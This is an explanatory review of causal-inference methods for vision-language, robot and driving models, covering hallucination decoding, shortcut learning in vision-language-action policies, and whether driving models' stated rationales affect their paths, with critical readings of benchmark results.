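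*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) showed that very simple methods, including one that answers at random, beat published results on some or all question types in the VQA-CP benchmark. High VQA-CP scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has started to use the image properly.

Researchers have since applied similar subtractions to robot actions and to the choice of training data. In *MMEmb-R1*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured an evaluator model's confidence that two items matched, with and without a rationale, and kept only the rationales that raised it. They cite causal intervention as the inspiration, but the comparison requires no causal graph.

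### The same idea against hallucinated objects

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. Visual contrastive decoding, a method from 2023, tries to prevent it with a similar subtraction at every word. The model processes the original image and a copy covered in noise, and the corrected score is

(1 + α) × score with the original − α × score with the noisy copy.

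Suppose a picture shows a table with a plate but no chair. The model gives "chair" a score of 4 and "plate" 3.8 with the original image, and 4.5 and 1 with the noisy copy. With α = 1, "chair" falls to 3.5 and "plate" rises to 6.6. The method assumes that the noisy copy brings out the model's habits, and that subtracting the noisy copy's scores therefore leaves what the model got from the image.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that this assumption fails on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a picture. The noisy copy made the model answer "no" more often rather than imagine objects, so subtracting its scores produced more "yes" answers. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on one part of POPE, where the model had been saying "yes" too rarely, but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another, where it already said "yes" too often. A crude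 rule that changed close decisions to "yes" reached 89.6% on the first part.

Contrastive decoding also discards words whose probability is far below that of the most likely word, usually less than a tenth of it. This filter can improve accuracy independently of the image comparison. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the correct answer is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The filter removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, has the same effect.

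*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests to written descriptions and newer models. The table gives its results for LLaVA-1.5.

| How the model chooses words | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% |
| The same, with random noise in place of the image comparison | 51.4% |
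| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

Greedy decoding beat both contrastive methods tested on captions from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. On POPE, adding one constant to the "yes" score for every question worked better than all three contrastive methods tested. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said that an object was present, visual contrastive decoding pushed it further towards "yes" in 96.5% of cases.

Bendre and colleagues also examined the network's internal state. It contained good information about whether the object was present, with both the original and the altered input, and the subtraction removed most of what the two states had in common. They conclude that the correction is unrelated to hallucination. This is a little too strong for one of the methods, self-introspective decoding, whose correction ranked hallucinated answers below correct ones 69% of the time (chance would be 50%). But it still pushed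 both kinds of answer towards "yes" on average.

Later methods try to fix the comparison or move it inside the network. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) replaces the noisy copy with a learned one that brings out more plausible hallucinations. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) draws a causal graph in which visual and language biases distort the model's attention, and adjusts the attention to each input. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) estimates the effect of separate routes within the attention mechanism and weakens those that carry language biases. Measuring the effect of each change is better than assuming it, but these methods still need to be tested against greedy decoding and random changes of equal size.

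### Why recordings do not reveal the causal variables

The methods described so far take the relevant variables as given, such as the apple's colour or the question, but a camera supplies only pixels. Causal representation learning tries to find the variables behind the pixels. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is impossible in general from observational data alone. For instance, if two hidden factors are independent and follow the same bell curve, their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, are also independent and follow that curve, so no amount of observational data can show which pair is the real one.

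Watching how things change over time does not solve the problem either. Suppose two cups of tea cool separately. Each minute, the first keeps 50% of its warmth above room temperature and the second keeps 90%. A model could represent the warmth of each cup, a and b. It could also represent the total, s = a + b, together with b. Since a = s − b, the next total is

0.5 × (s − b) + 0.9 × b = 0.5 × s + 0.4 × b.

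Both models predict every recording perfectly, but the first has no arrow between its two variables, while the second has an arrow from b to s.

An intervention can distinguish the two models. Suppose the first cup is 4 degrees above room temperature and the second is 10 degrees above, and someone instantly cools the second cup to room temperature. The variables go from (4, 10) to (4, 0) in the first model and from (14, 10) to (4, 0) in the second. If the learner knows that the intervention affected only one variable, it can reject the second model, where both changed. Labels for some of the factors, or restrictions on how the variables may affect each other, can also help. Even then, the learner usually recovers each variable only up to a change of units or labels.

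### InfluenceField

Yang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *InfluenceField*, applied this reasoning to a vision-language model. They inserted a module between the image encoder and the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B. It works as follows:

1. The module arranges the image's features on a grid of 14 × 14 locations.
2. It calculates how strongly each location influences every other. The influence of A on B can differ from that of B on A.
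3. It passes information along these influences three times and sends the result to the language part.
4. To represent an intervention, it replaces the features around one location, for example with a learned pattern that stands for a missing object, and repeats the same calculation.

If someone asks what would have happened without the middle domino in a row, the module can remove it from the grid and work out what happens to the dominoes after it.

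The counterfactual training aims to keep the features of unaffected regions the same when colour or background changes. It also aims to make features change under an intervention in line with the result of running that intervention in a simulator.

Yang and colleagues prove that such training recovers the correct graph of which locations affect which if it covers interventions at every location from all relevant starting states, its errors are zero, and different edited states never lead to the same next state. The features at each location may still be encoded differently from the true ones. The theorem applies to the module's complete calculation, not to the influence strengths in step 2 alone.

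No real training run meets these conditions. A version for simple linear systems allows small errors, but the limit for the simulator is about 10^(−14), and the trained models' errors were between 0.0037 and 0.15. Results from the simulator still support the general argument. The score for recovering the correct arrows, out of 1, rose from 0.16 without interventions in training to 0.52 with interventions at half the locations and 0.91 with interventions at all of them.

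On CausalVQA, the benchmark of real videos, InfluenceField raised accuracy from 54.3% to 67.4%, compared with 84.7% for people. In control experiments, an ordinary module of the same size raised accuracy by 4.8 points, the grid and its influences added 2.3, and the causal training objectives added the remaining 6.0 of the 13.1-point gain. A version trained without those objectives, but with the altered colours and backgrounds as ordinary extra data, scored 4.5 points below the full model. So roughly a third to a half of the gain depended on the causal objectives.

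Those objectives could still work merely by discouraging the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data (regularisation). To test this, the researchers shuffled the simulator's examples so that each intervention was paired with the wrong outcome.

| Training on interventions | Descriptive questions | Planning questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
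| Wrong outcomes | 78.3% | 69.7% | 56.3% |
| Correct outcomes | 79.0% | 73.2% | 61.0% |

For descriptive questions, the wrong outcomes helped almost as much as the correct ones, so most of that gain did not come from causal content. For planning and counterfactual questions, only the correct outcomes helped. This is the best evidence in these studies that causal information itself improved a multimodal model, although only by two or three points.

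The researchers also reversed the direction of every influence in the trained model. Accuracy fell by 11.1 points on planning questions and 1.8 on descriptive ones. The model therefore uses the directions it has learned, but this does not show that they are correct. In the simulator, where the researchers could measure the effects of interventions, the learned directions agreed with those effects 82% of the time.

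The evidence on robustness is weaker. InfluenceField lost an average of 5.9 points on new scenes, combinations, wordings or interventions, while the original model lost 7.3. All four tests used material from CausalVQA, and the loss was largest, at 7.8 points, for new kinds of intervention. On NExT-QA, a video benchmark that the model had not trained on, the gain was 2.6 points overall, 4.4 on causal questions and only 0.4 on descriptive ones. This fits the claim that some causal learning transferred.

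InfluenceField's counterfactual training relies on simulators because they can run the same scene twice, with and without an object. Most real videos have no such second version, so developers who use the method on real scenes have to assume that what the model learned from simulated objects still applies.

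## Can causal interventions make robots follow instructions?

Most robot models learn by imitation. A person operates the robot, and developers train the model to predict the person's next movement. Several things in the recordings usually coincide with each movement, so the model can predict well from a cue that played no part in the person's decision, and then fail once it controls the robot.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This works on the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the model never starts braking. A model trained on images without the dashboard has to respond to pedestrians instead, and drives well.

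The same problem occurs with less artificial inputs. In a driving-game experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, models that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than models without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The recent path shows what the driver was just doing, which helps predict the driver's next action but is a poor guide to how the car should respond to the road.

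To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs hidden, so ten inputs gave 2^10 = 1,024 candidate sets of causes. They then experimented to find the right set, either by running the network with different subsets hidden and using the rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differed most between candidate sets. The method assumes that the inputs are already separate, meaningful factors, which raw camera images are not.

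### When the scene replaces the instruction

In today's robot arms, the misleading cue is often the scene. Developers commonly test these arms on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They first fine-tune a vision-language-action model on demonstrations of the same tasks.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion parameters, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5.

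| Success on LIBERO | With instruction | Without | Without, LIBERO-Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

In LIBERO-Goal, one of the four groups of tasks, a single scene supports ten goals, so the robot needs the instruction to identify the right one. In the other groups, the task is largely clear from the scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave OpenVLA-OFT instructions that conflicted with the scene and found that it follows the instruction where that is the only cue to the task. So the model can use language, but it didn't need to in most of its training scenes.

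This does no harm until someone gives the robot a new instruction. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks that use LIBERO's scene layouts with different instructions. For example, the robot may have to pick up an object that was only part of the background in training. Some tasks add objects that were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
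|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

To test whether the familiar object was drawing the arm away, Fang and colleagues removed it and repeated the same instructions on one group of tasks. The success rate of π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the average for the three models rose from 20% to 40%. This intervention shows that the object's presence causes many of the failures. Some of the improvement might come from having fewer objects to grab or bump into, which the researchers could have checked by removing a different object. Even without the familiar object, π0.5 failed nearly half the time, so part of the problem is that it cannot perform the new movement.

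### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, resembles the bias subtraction used in visual question answering. It compares the action that the model proposes with the instruction to the action that the scene alone suggests, and exaggerates the difference:

guided action = vision-only action + ω × (instructed action − vision-only action).

Setting ω = 1 gives the instructed action unchanged, and larger values give the instruction more influence. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more heavily on the scene. Raising ω too far made the movements inaccurate.

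There are two ways to get the vision-only action. The training-free variant runs the same model again with no instruction. The other variant trains a separate vision-only policy on the same demonstrations. The results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF were:

| Source of the vision-only action | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
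| Same model, no instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Separate vision-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

With the separate policy, guidance was better at stopping the old task than at completing the new one. Completions of the old task fell by 24.7 points, while completions of the new one rose by only 8.5. The other models gained less, with π0 rising from 9.6% to 10.4% and OpenVLA-OFT from 0.4% to 2.1%.

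Image generators use a similar technique, and their developers usually hide the text at random during training so that one model can generate images with or without it. When Fang and colleagues tried this on π0.5, success on one group of tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, apparently because the model had learned to act without relying on instructions.

There were also trials on a real arm, ten per instruction. In each scene, π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each of two others. Guidance with a separate vision-only policy raised success by 17.2 points on average, but it helped much more when the robot had to put the same cup in different places than when it had to choose among three identical cups. In the scene with three cups, the robot had mostly practised taking the middle one. When told to take the left cup, it went for the middle one in eight trials out of ten without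 guidance and seven with it.

Fang and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less practised tasks. Adding up their results gives:

| Demonstrations of each task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Guidance helped at every level, but a second demonstration of each task helped about as much as adding guidance to the first, without slowing the robot down. Guidance with the separate policy nearly doubled the memory needed and raised the time to compute each plan from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

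### CofactVLA

*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a more elaborate correction for π0.5. It argues that simple subtraction also magnifies noise in the difference between the two actions and can push the arm into movements unlike any in the training data.

π0.5 plans by starting from random numbers and turning them into a series of movements in small steps. The direction of each step is called a velocity. Let v be the velocity with the instruction and u the velocity without it. CofactVLA splits v into a part that points along u and a remainder at right angles to u, then adds more of the remainder:

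remainder = v − (v·u / u·u) × u

corrected velocity = v + γ × remainder.

Here v·u is the dot product, which multiplies the matching components of v and u and adds the results. Zhang, Wu and colleagues set γ to 2.

A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from guidance. Suppose the instructed action is (3, 1) and the vision-only action is (2, 0). The difference is (1, 1), so guidance with weight 2 gives

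(2, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (4, 2).

For the projection, v·u is 6 and u·u is 4, so the part of (3, 1) that lies along (2, 0) is 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0). The remainder is (0, 1). With weight 1.5, the corrected action is

(3, 1) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (3, 2.5).

Guidance makes the arm move further in the direction the scene suggested, from 3 to 4, as well as in the new direction. The projection changes only the movement in the new direction. This supports the claim that the projection is gentler, but it also means that the projection never removes movement in the direction the scene suggested. Zhang, Wu and colleagues say the projection eradicates visual bias, but their formula does not do this.

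The difference matters most when the instruction and the scene favour opposite actions. Suppose the familiar cup is on the right and the named cup is on the left. The vision-only action is (2, 0), and the instruction weakens it to (1, 0) without reversing the arm. Guidance with weight 4 gives (2, 0) + 4 × (−1, 0) = (−2, 0), towards the named cup. The projection leaves (1, 0) unchanged at any weight because there is no remainder to add. Real plans contain many numbers, so such exact alignment is unlikely, but the projection will be weak whenever the conflict lies mostly along one line.

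CofactVLA's other component corrects the model's internal features before the model plans any movement. It finds directions in which the features vary more without the instruction than with it, treats these as visual bias, and removes 15% of the features' component in those directions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues prove that these directions are the biased ones, but the proof assumes that bias and useful information lie in separate directions and that the comparison ranks the biased ones highest. Only experiments can show whether these assumptions hold for π0.5.

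### The evidence for CofactVLA

On standard LIBERO, CofactVLA scored 98.5%, against 96.9% for π0.5. In the ablations, the baseline scored 97.0%, the feature correction alone 97.5%, the projection alone 98.0% and both together 98.5%. A version that used Counterfactual Action Guidance scored 97.5%.

These gaps are small. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested over ten episodes. If that means ten per task, as their whole-number scores suggest, each average covers 400 episodes, and the complete method would have beaten its baseline by six episodes and guidance by four. In the comparison with guidance, the projection's row is identical to the complete method's, so it seems to include the feature correction. The projection alone would be only two episodes ahead of guidance.

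More importantly, standard LIBERO is a poor test of instruction following, because OpenVLA-OFT can complete most of the tasks without any instruction. The paper has no results on LIBERO-CF, which would have tested instruction following directly.

It does have results on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording, the light, the background, the image quality or the layout of objects. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 variants and notes that the language variants reword the instruction but keep the intended task. LIBERO-Plus therefore measures robustness to several distribution shifts, but none of its variants give the robot a different task in the same scene.

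CofactVLA scored 69.1% on it, and the paper calls this a new state of the art. The comparison includes π0, at 53.6%, but omits π0.5, the model that CofactVLA modifies. Other papers supply the missing figures for models that, like CofactVLA, trained only on standard LIBERO:

| Model | LIBERO-Plus | In the CofactVLA comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 53.6% | Yes |
| OpenVLA-OFT, variant "m" | 67.9% | Yes |
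| CofactVLA | 69.1% | Yes |
| OpenVLA-OFT, standard version | 69.6% | No |
| ABot-M0 | 80.5% | No |
| π0.5 | 84.4% | No |

The score for the standard OpenVLA-OFT comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. *ABot-M0* (2026) appeared in February, six months before CofactVLA, and *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 89.6% in July. The π0.5 figure comes from *CogACT2* (2026), and *ΔWAM* (2026) implies a similar 85.7%.

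So CofactVLA did about 15 points worse than published results for the model it was supposed to improve. The correction may not be the cause, since the training setups may differ. To find out, Zhang, Wu and colleagues would need to train π0.5 in their own setup, with and without the correction, and test both versions on LIBERO-Plus. The benchmark results so far provide no evidence that the method improves robustness.

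The real-robot results look much stronger. Across four tasks with 100 trials each, CofactVLA averaged 90.8% in the original setting, against 71.0% for π0.5. When the researchers changed the setting, CofactVLA averaged 75.8% and π0.5 averaged 23.5%. π0.5 fell furthest on moving a tennis ball between plates, from 100% to 0%, after the researchers covered the table with a blue checkered cloth and swapped the plates for paler ones.

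Almost all these changes were to the surroundings. The researchers added distracting objects, such as a tomato and a piece of watermelon near the apple the robot had to pick up, or covered the table. Only one task had a changed instruction, which was just reworded ("pick into" for "put on"). The robot never had to do a different task in a familiar scene. These changes test visual robustness, which is valuable but is not the problem the method was designed to solve.

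It is also unclear why the correction would help with a tablecloth. The cloth is in the model's input both with and without the instruction, so if it causes the model to misplace the ball, comparing the two runs should not reveal the ball's position. The ablations used only simulated LIBERO tasks, so they cannot show which component produced the gain on the real robot. In a separate comparison on nine familiar tasks, CofactVLA beat π0.5 by only 3.7 percentage points (96.7% to 93.0%).

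### Is removing the instruction a counterfactual?

Counterfactual Action Guidance and CofactVLA both rely on running the model without an instruction, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues call a counterfactual run. This run is an intervention on the model's input because it blanks the instruction and leaves the image unchanged. It is also a counterfactual in Pearl's sense if the runs with and without the instruction start from the same random numbers.

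The separate vision-only policy does not meet that definition because it is a different network with different weights, yet it did better than the training-free variant. Fang and colleagues suggest that it gives a cleaner estimate of the behavior the scene alone prompts. This is plausible because π0.5 learned from demonstrations with instructions, so its response to a blank instruction may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Performance seems to depend on how well the visual habit is estimated, whether or not the estimate comes from a true counterfactual.

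The causal graph in CofactVLA has a related problem. One arrow runs from the image to a "visual confounder" and another runs from that variable to the action, so by the usual definition the variable is a mediator, not a confounder. The actual confounder is again the way people recorded the demonstrations, and blanking the instruction at run time does not change what the model learned from them.

A blank instruction doesn't isolate a single effect either. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects to new places and found that five of six models almost always went to the object's old location. They also kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT still went to the usual place for that scene, but π0, and usually π0.5, went to where the newly named object had been in training, so the instruction itself had become a shortcut for these two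 models. Later experiments on π0.5's internal pathways showed that the same instruction also helps it find the object in the image. Guidance that strengthens the whole instruction therefore strengthens both the model's ability to find the object and the shortcut that sends the arm to the wrong place.

### Changing the training instead

Two papers from October 2026 propose ways to prevent shortcuts during training. Gerigk and colleagues, whose robot models had learned to identify the task from the camera angle, developed a method called task scrubbing. A small classifier predicts the task from the model's visual features, while training adjusts those features to make the classifier fail. The model can no longer rely on a stable visual cue to identify the task, so using the instruction becomes easier.

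The table gives success rates in simulation when Gerigk and colleagues paired each instruction with the same camera angle as in training, and when they paired it with the wrong one.

| Model | Swapped angles, before | Swapped angles, after | Familiar angles, before | Familiar angles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 73% | 62% | 74% |
| π0 | 0% | 48% | 70% | 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 28% | 66% | 45% |

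The method worked well for SmolVLA, a much smaller model, and for π0. For π0.5 it failed in one of three training runs, and success with the familiar angles fell by 21 points. On a real robot, the method raised the success rate of a SmolVLA variant that had relied entirely on the cup's colour and the background from 0% to 100% in tests where the researchers swapped these cues.

Reducing the models' attention to the image did not have the same effect. More than 90% of the measured influence on the choice of task then came from language, but π0.5 still followed the camera angle in 79% of trials with swapped angles.

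All these experiments used two tasks at a time, and the method needs a label for each task. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the scrubbing strength partly based on success with swapped cues. A developer who does not know which cue will change could not tune it that way.

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, changed the training data for π0.5. They identified three shortcuts. An object close to the wrist camera can attract the arm even if the instruction names another. A familiar noun can trigger the usual movement even if the verb has changed. And a gripper that has closed on nothing may lift anyway, because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows. They made one change for each:

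- They used an image generator to add distracting objects to the wrist camera's view, away from the path of the grasp.
- They added detailed captions that state the movement, the object and its position.
- They added recordings of random movements and failed attempts, and labelled each part with what the robot actually did.

A test of the results on a real robot used 50 layouts absent from training. In each, the robot had to put a named object in a named container.

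| Training or correction | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% |
| Twice as many ordinary demonstrations | 48% |
| "Negative guidance", a correction at run time | 46% |
| Distracting objects only | 52% |
| Detailed captions only | 54% |
| Random and failed movements only | 56% |
| All three changes | 84% |

With 50 trials each, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the doubling from 42% to 84% is too large for that. More data alone cannot explain the doubling either, because adding 500 ordinary demonstrations instead of the 400 extra recordings raised success by only six points.

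The best evidence that causal knowledge helped comes from a control experiment on where the distracting objects were placed. When Liu and colleagues put them anywhere in the image, including in the path of the grasp, the success rate was 40%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. An object in the way should change the robot's movement, so the recorded movement was no longer correct for an image edited this way. The edits helped only when the researchers knew which changes should not affect the action. Perturbot uses no causal graph, but a graph expresses this kind of knowledge.

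Liu and colleagues also built a score that tests for shortcuts without running the robot. It compares the model's planned movement before and after an edit to its input, with the random numbers held fixed. Let R be the size of the response to edits that should not matter, as a share of the correct movement, and S the share of the required change that the model makes when an edit should matter. The score is

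2 × S × (1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A model that makes 60% of the required changes and has a spurious response of 30% scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.65. A model that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores 0. Across 36 trained models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success at avoiding these shortcuts on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Removing the wrist camera shows why both halves of the score are necessary. The robot chose the distracting object less often, falling from 68% of trials to 12%, but its choice of the right object also fell, from 88% to 48%.

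The gains from these methods are hard to compare because nearly every paper uses its own test. Two of the papers compare changing the data with correcting the model at run time. In Fang and colleagues' real-robot trials, a second demonstration of each task helped about as much as guidance. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the data changes added 42 points and negative guidance added four. Negative guidance made the model respond more to the right evidence, raising the average score above from 0.24 to 0.35, but this hardly improved its success. Fang and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern, with larger gains in touching the right object than in completing the task. Corrections at run time can redirect a movement, but the model must already be able to perform it.

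In Liu and colleagues' closest equivalent to LIBERO-CF, a simulated scene is set up for one familiar task, but the robot is told to do another with the same object, such as moving a stapler instead of pressing it. The robot followed the instructed verb in 36% of trials with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with Perturbot. This gain is much larger than guidance achieved on LIBERO-CF, but the robot had practised both movements in training, whereas LIBERO-CF often requires movements that were not practised in training.

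## Does a driving model's stated reasoning determine how it drives?

Some driving models write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they plan a path. Developers hope that this will improve the driving and make it easier to check. Driving models learn mostly by imitation, so they can pick up shortcuts, such as relying on a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Training a model to name the real cause of each decision might prevent this.

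However, a rationale can match the path without affecting it. The part of the model that plans the path usually receives the camera images as well as the rationale, so a pedestrian in the images can lead the model to write about the pedestrian and, separately, to brake. The scene is then a confounder of the rationale and the path. In some designs, the rationale cannot affect the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought (2026)*, a survey of driving models, describes architectures that produce both from the same visual features, with neither depending on the other. In other designs, the only way to find out whether the rationale affects the path is to change the rationale while keeping the scene the same.

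### Tying each decision to its cause

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduces a driving model of the same name, argues for causal rationales. It identifies three faults in existing collections of driving rationales. Some rationales gave vague advice, such as to be cautious. Others cited conditions that had little to do with the decision, such as sunny weather. Still others mentioned events that happened after the decision, because the annotators had watched the whole video.

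The researchers designed their own dataset, Chain of Causation, to avoid these faults. An annotator works through each video as follows:

1. Find the moment just before the driver does something new, usually half a second before the car starts to slow down, speed up or move sideways.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list the things in the scene that might matter, such as a stopped car or a red light.
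3. Watch the next six seconds, and choose what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, with at most one of each.
4. Write a rationale that explains the decision using only things from the list in step 2.

The rules favour the immediate cause. If the driver stopped behind another car at a red light, the rationale should cite the stopped car. The dataset has 700,000 video segments. People label roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure.

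These labels record what an annotator believes caused the driver's decision. Nobody removed the stopped car to see whether the driver would have kept going. The annotator is probably right in most everyday scenes, but if the driver slowed down for something the annotator missed, the model learns the wrong cause.

### What Alpamayo-R1 gained

Alpamayo-R1 first learns to predict the car's path over about six seconds, then learns to imitate the Chain of Causation rationales along with the paths. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for three things:

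- Good rationales. Another model compares each rationale with the reference one and grades it from 0 to 5.
- Consistency. A program turns the planned path into simple actions, such as slowing down gently, and checks whether they match the manoeuvre in the rationale.
- A good path, meaning one that is smooth, avoids collisions and stays close to what the human driver did.

On difficult scenes, a small version of the model generated six paths, the closest of which was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's path. The error was 0.994 metres for a model trained only on paths and 0.928 metres for one that named its actions but gave no causes, so naming the actions accounts for about half of the improvement.

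NVIDIA's researchers also let the model control a simulated car in 75 difficult scenarios. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the model without rationales. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two or three points, so this could easily be chance. In road tests, the model drove through city streets without human intervention.

The results for reinforcement learning show how loosely rationales and driving can be connected.

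| Training | Grade for rationales | Consistency score | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for rationales | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for rationales and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the rationales improved them a lot, but the paths became slightly less accurate and matched the rationales less often. The consistency reward fixed the mismatch. It may have made the path depend more on the rationale, or it may have made the model better at describing a path it would have taken anyway.

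*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional rationales, which improve the driving, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model chose its action. The study used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The models' driving paths often improved even where the rationale stayed the same or got worse, so much of the improvement apparently did not come through the rationale.

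### A model that revises its plan

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, proposed that a driving model should criticise its own plan before acting on it. Their model works as follows:

1. It writes a plan in words for the next 6.4 seconds, with times for each change of speed, direction or lane.
2. It either accepts the plan or starts to think about it.
3. If it thinks, it considers what would happen if it followed the plan, and writes down what is wrong.
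4. It writes a corrected plan and turns it into a path.

In one example, the model detects a pedestrian crossing the road and changes its plan so that the car slows down and waits. Whether to change the plan is a question about an intervention under Pearl's definitions, because the car has not yet moved.

To make the training data, Peng and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own plan and once with a plan taken from what the human driver did. If the human's plan led to a clearly better path, the model's plan was the problem. A larger model then explained what was wrong with the plan and how to change it.

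The finished model had a 17.6% lower path error than a model that predicted only paths, and its collision rate fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. It chose to reason in about 15% of scenes, mostly difficult ones. For each ablation, the table shows the error of the best of six paths and the average error of all six, in metres.

| Model | Best path | Average path |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan but never revises it | 0.841 | 1.622 |
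| Counterfactual VLA | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Counterfactual VLA with thinking switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Counterfactual VLA forced to think every time | 0.932 | 2.114 |
| Never revises, but trained again on the selected scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Never revises, but receives the human driver's plan | 0.483 | 0.997 |

With thinking switched off, the model kept about two-thirds of its improvement on the best path, and its average path was better than with thinking. Extra training on the selected scenes, without explanations, helped about as much. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on scenes where the earlier model had planned badly. Thinking adds some further gain when it is left to the model, but forcing the model to think in every scene made the plans worse.

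In the last row, giving the model the human driver's plan cut its error by more than 40%, which shows that words can strongly influence a path. But a timed plan is more like a command than an explanation, and a path can follow the plan closely even if the stated reason for the plan has no effect.

### Which things in the scene matter?

A model might also understand the causes in a scene without using its rationale to drive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this understanding in ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. It has 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference paths, all based on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore.

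Chembu and colleagues sort the things in each scene by their causal role. In their example, a car approaches an intersection with a green light. A pedestrian is standing by the crosswalk, and another car is parked on the right shoulder.

- The green light is active. Removing an active thing from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction.
- The pedestrian is dormant. Pedestrians at the kerb do not affect the car now, but they would if they stepped into the road. The definition requires that such a change could happen within half a second.
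- The parked car is a distractor. It is easy to see but has no plausible way of affecting what the car is doing.

The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. For instance, a model may have to work out what would change if the light turned red, or whether a car that drove on would still have done so if the light had been red. For other questions, the model has to identify the causal relations.

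The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%. Four driving models scored below chance, including Alpamayo 1.5 (36.9%), the successor to Alpamayo-R1.

Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it. One driving model, ORION, scored zero on the multiple-choice questions, and they attribute the score to unreadable answers. Poor causal understanding alone would not explain a zero, since a model that guessed in the right format would score higher.

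They also compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from.

| General-purpose model | Score | Driving model | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 66.0% | OpenREAD | 63.8% | −2.3 points |
| InternVL | 62.9% | RecogDrive | 54.3% | −8.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 66.0% | UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | −11.2 points |
| Cosmos-Reason | 70.6% | Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | −33.7 points |

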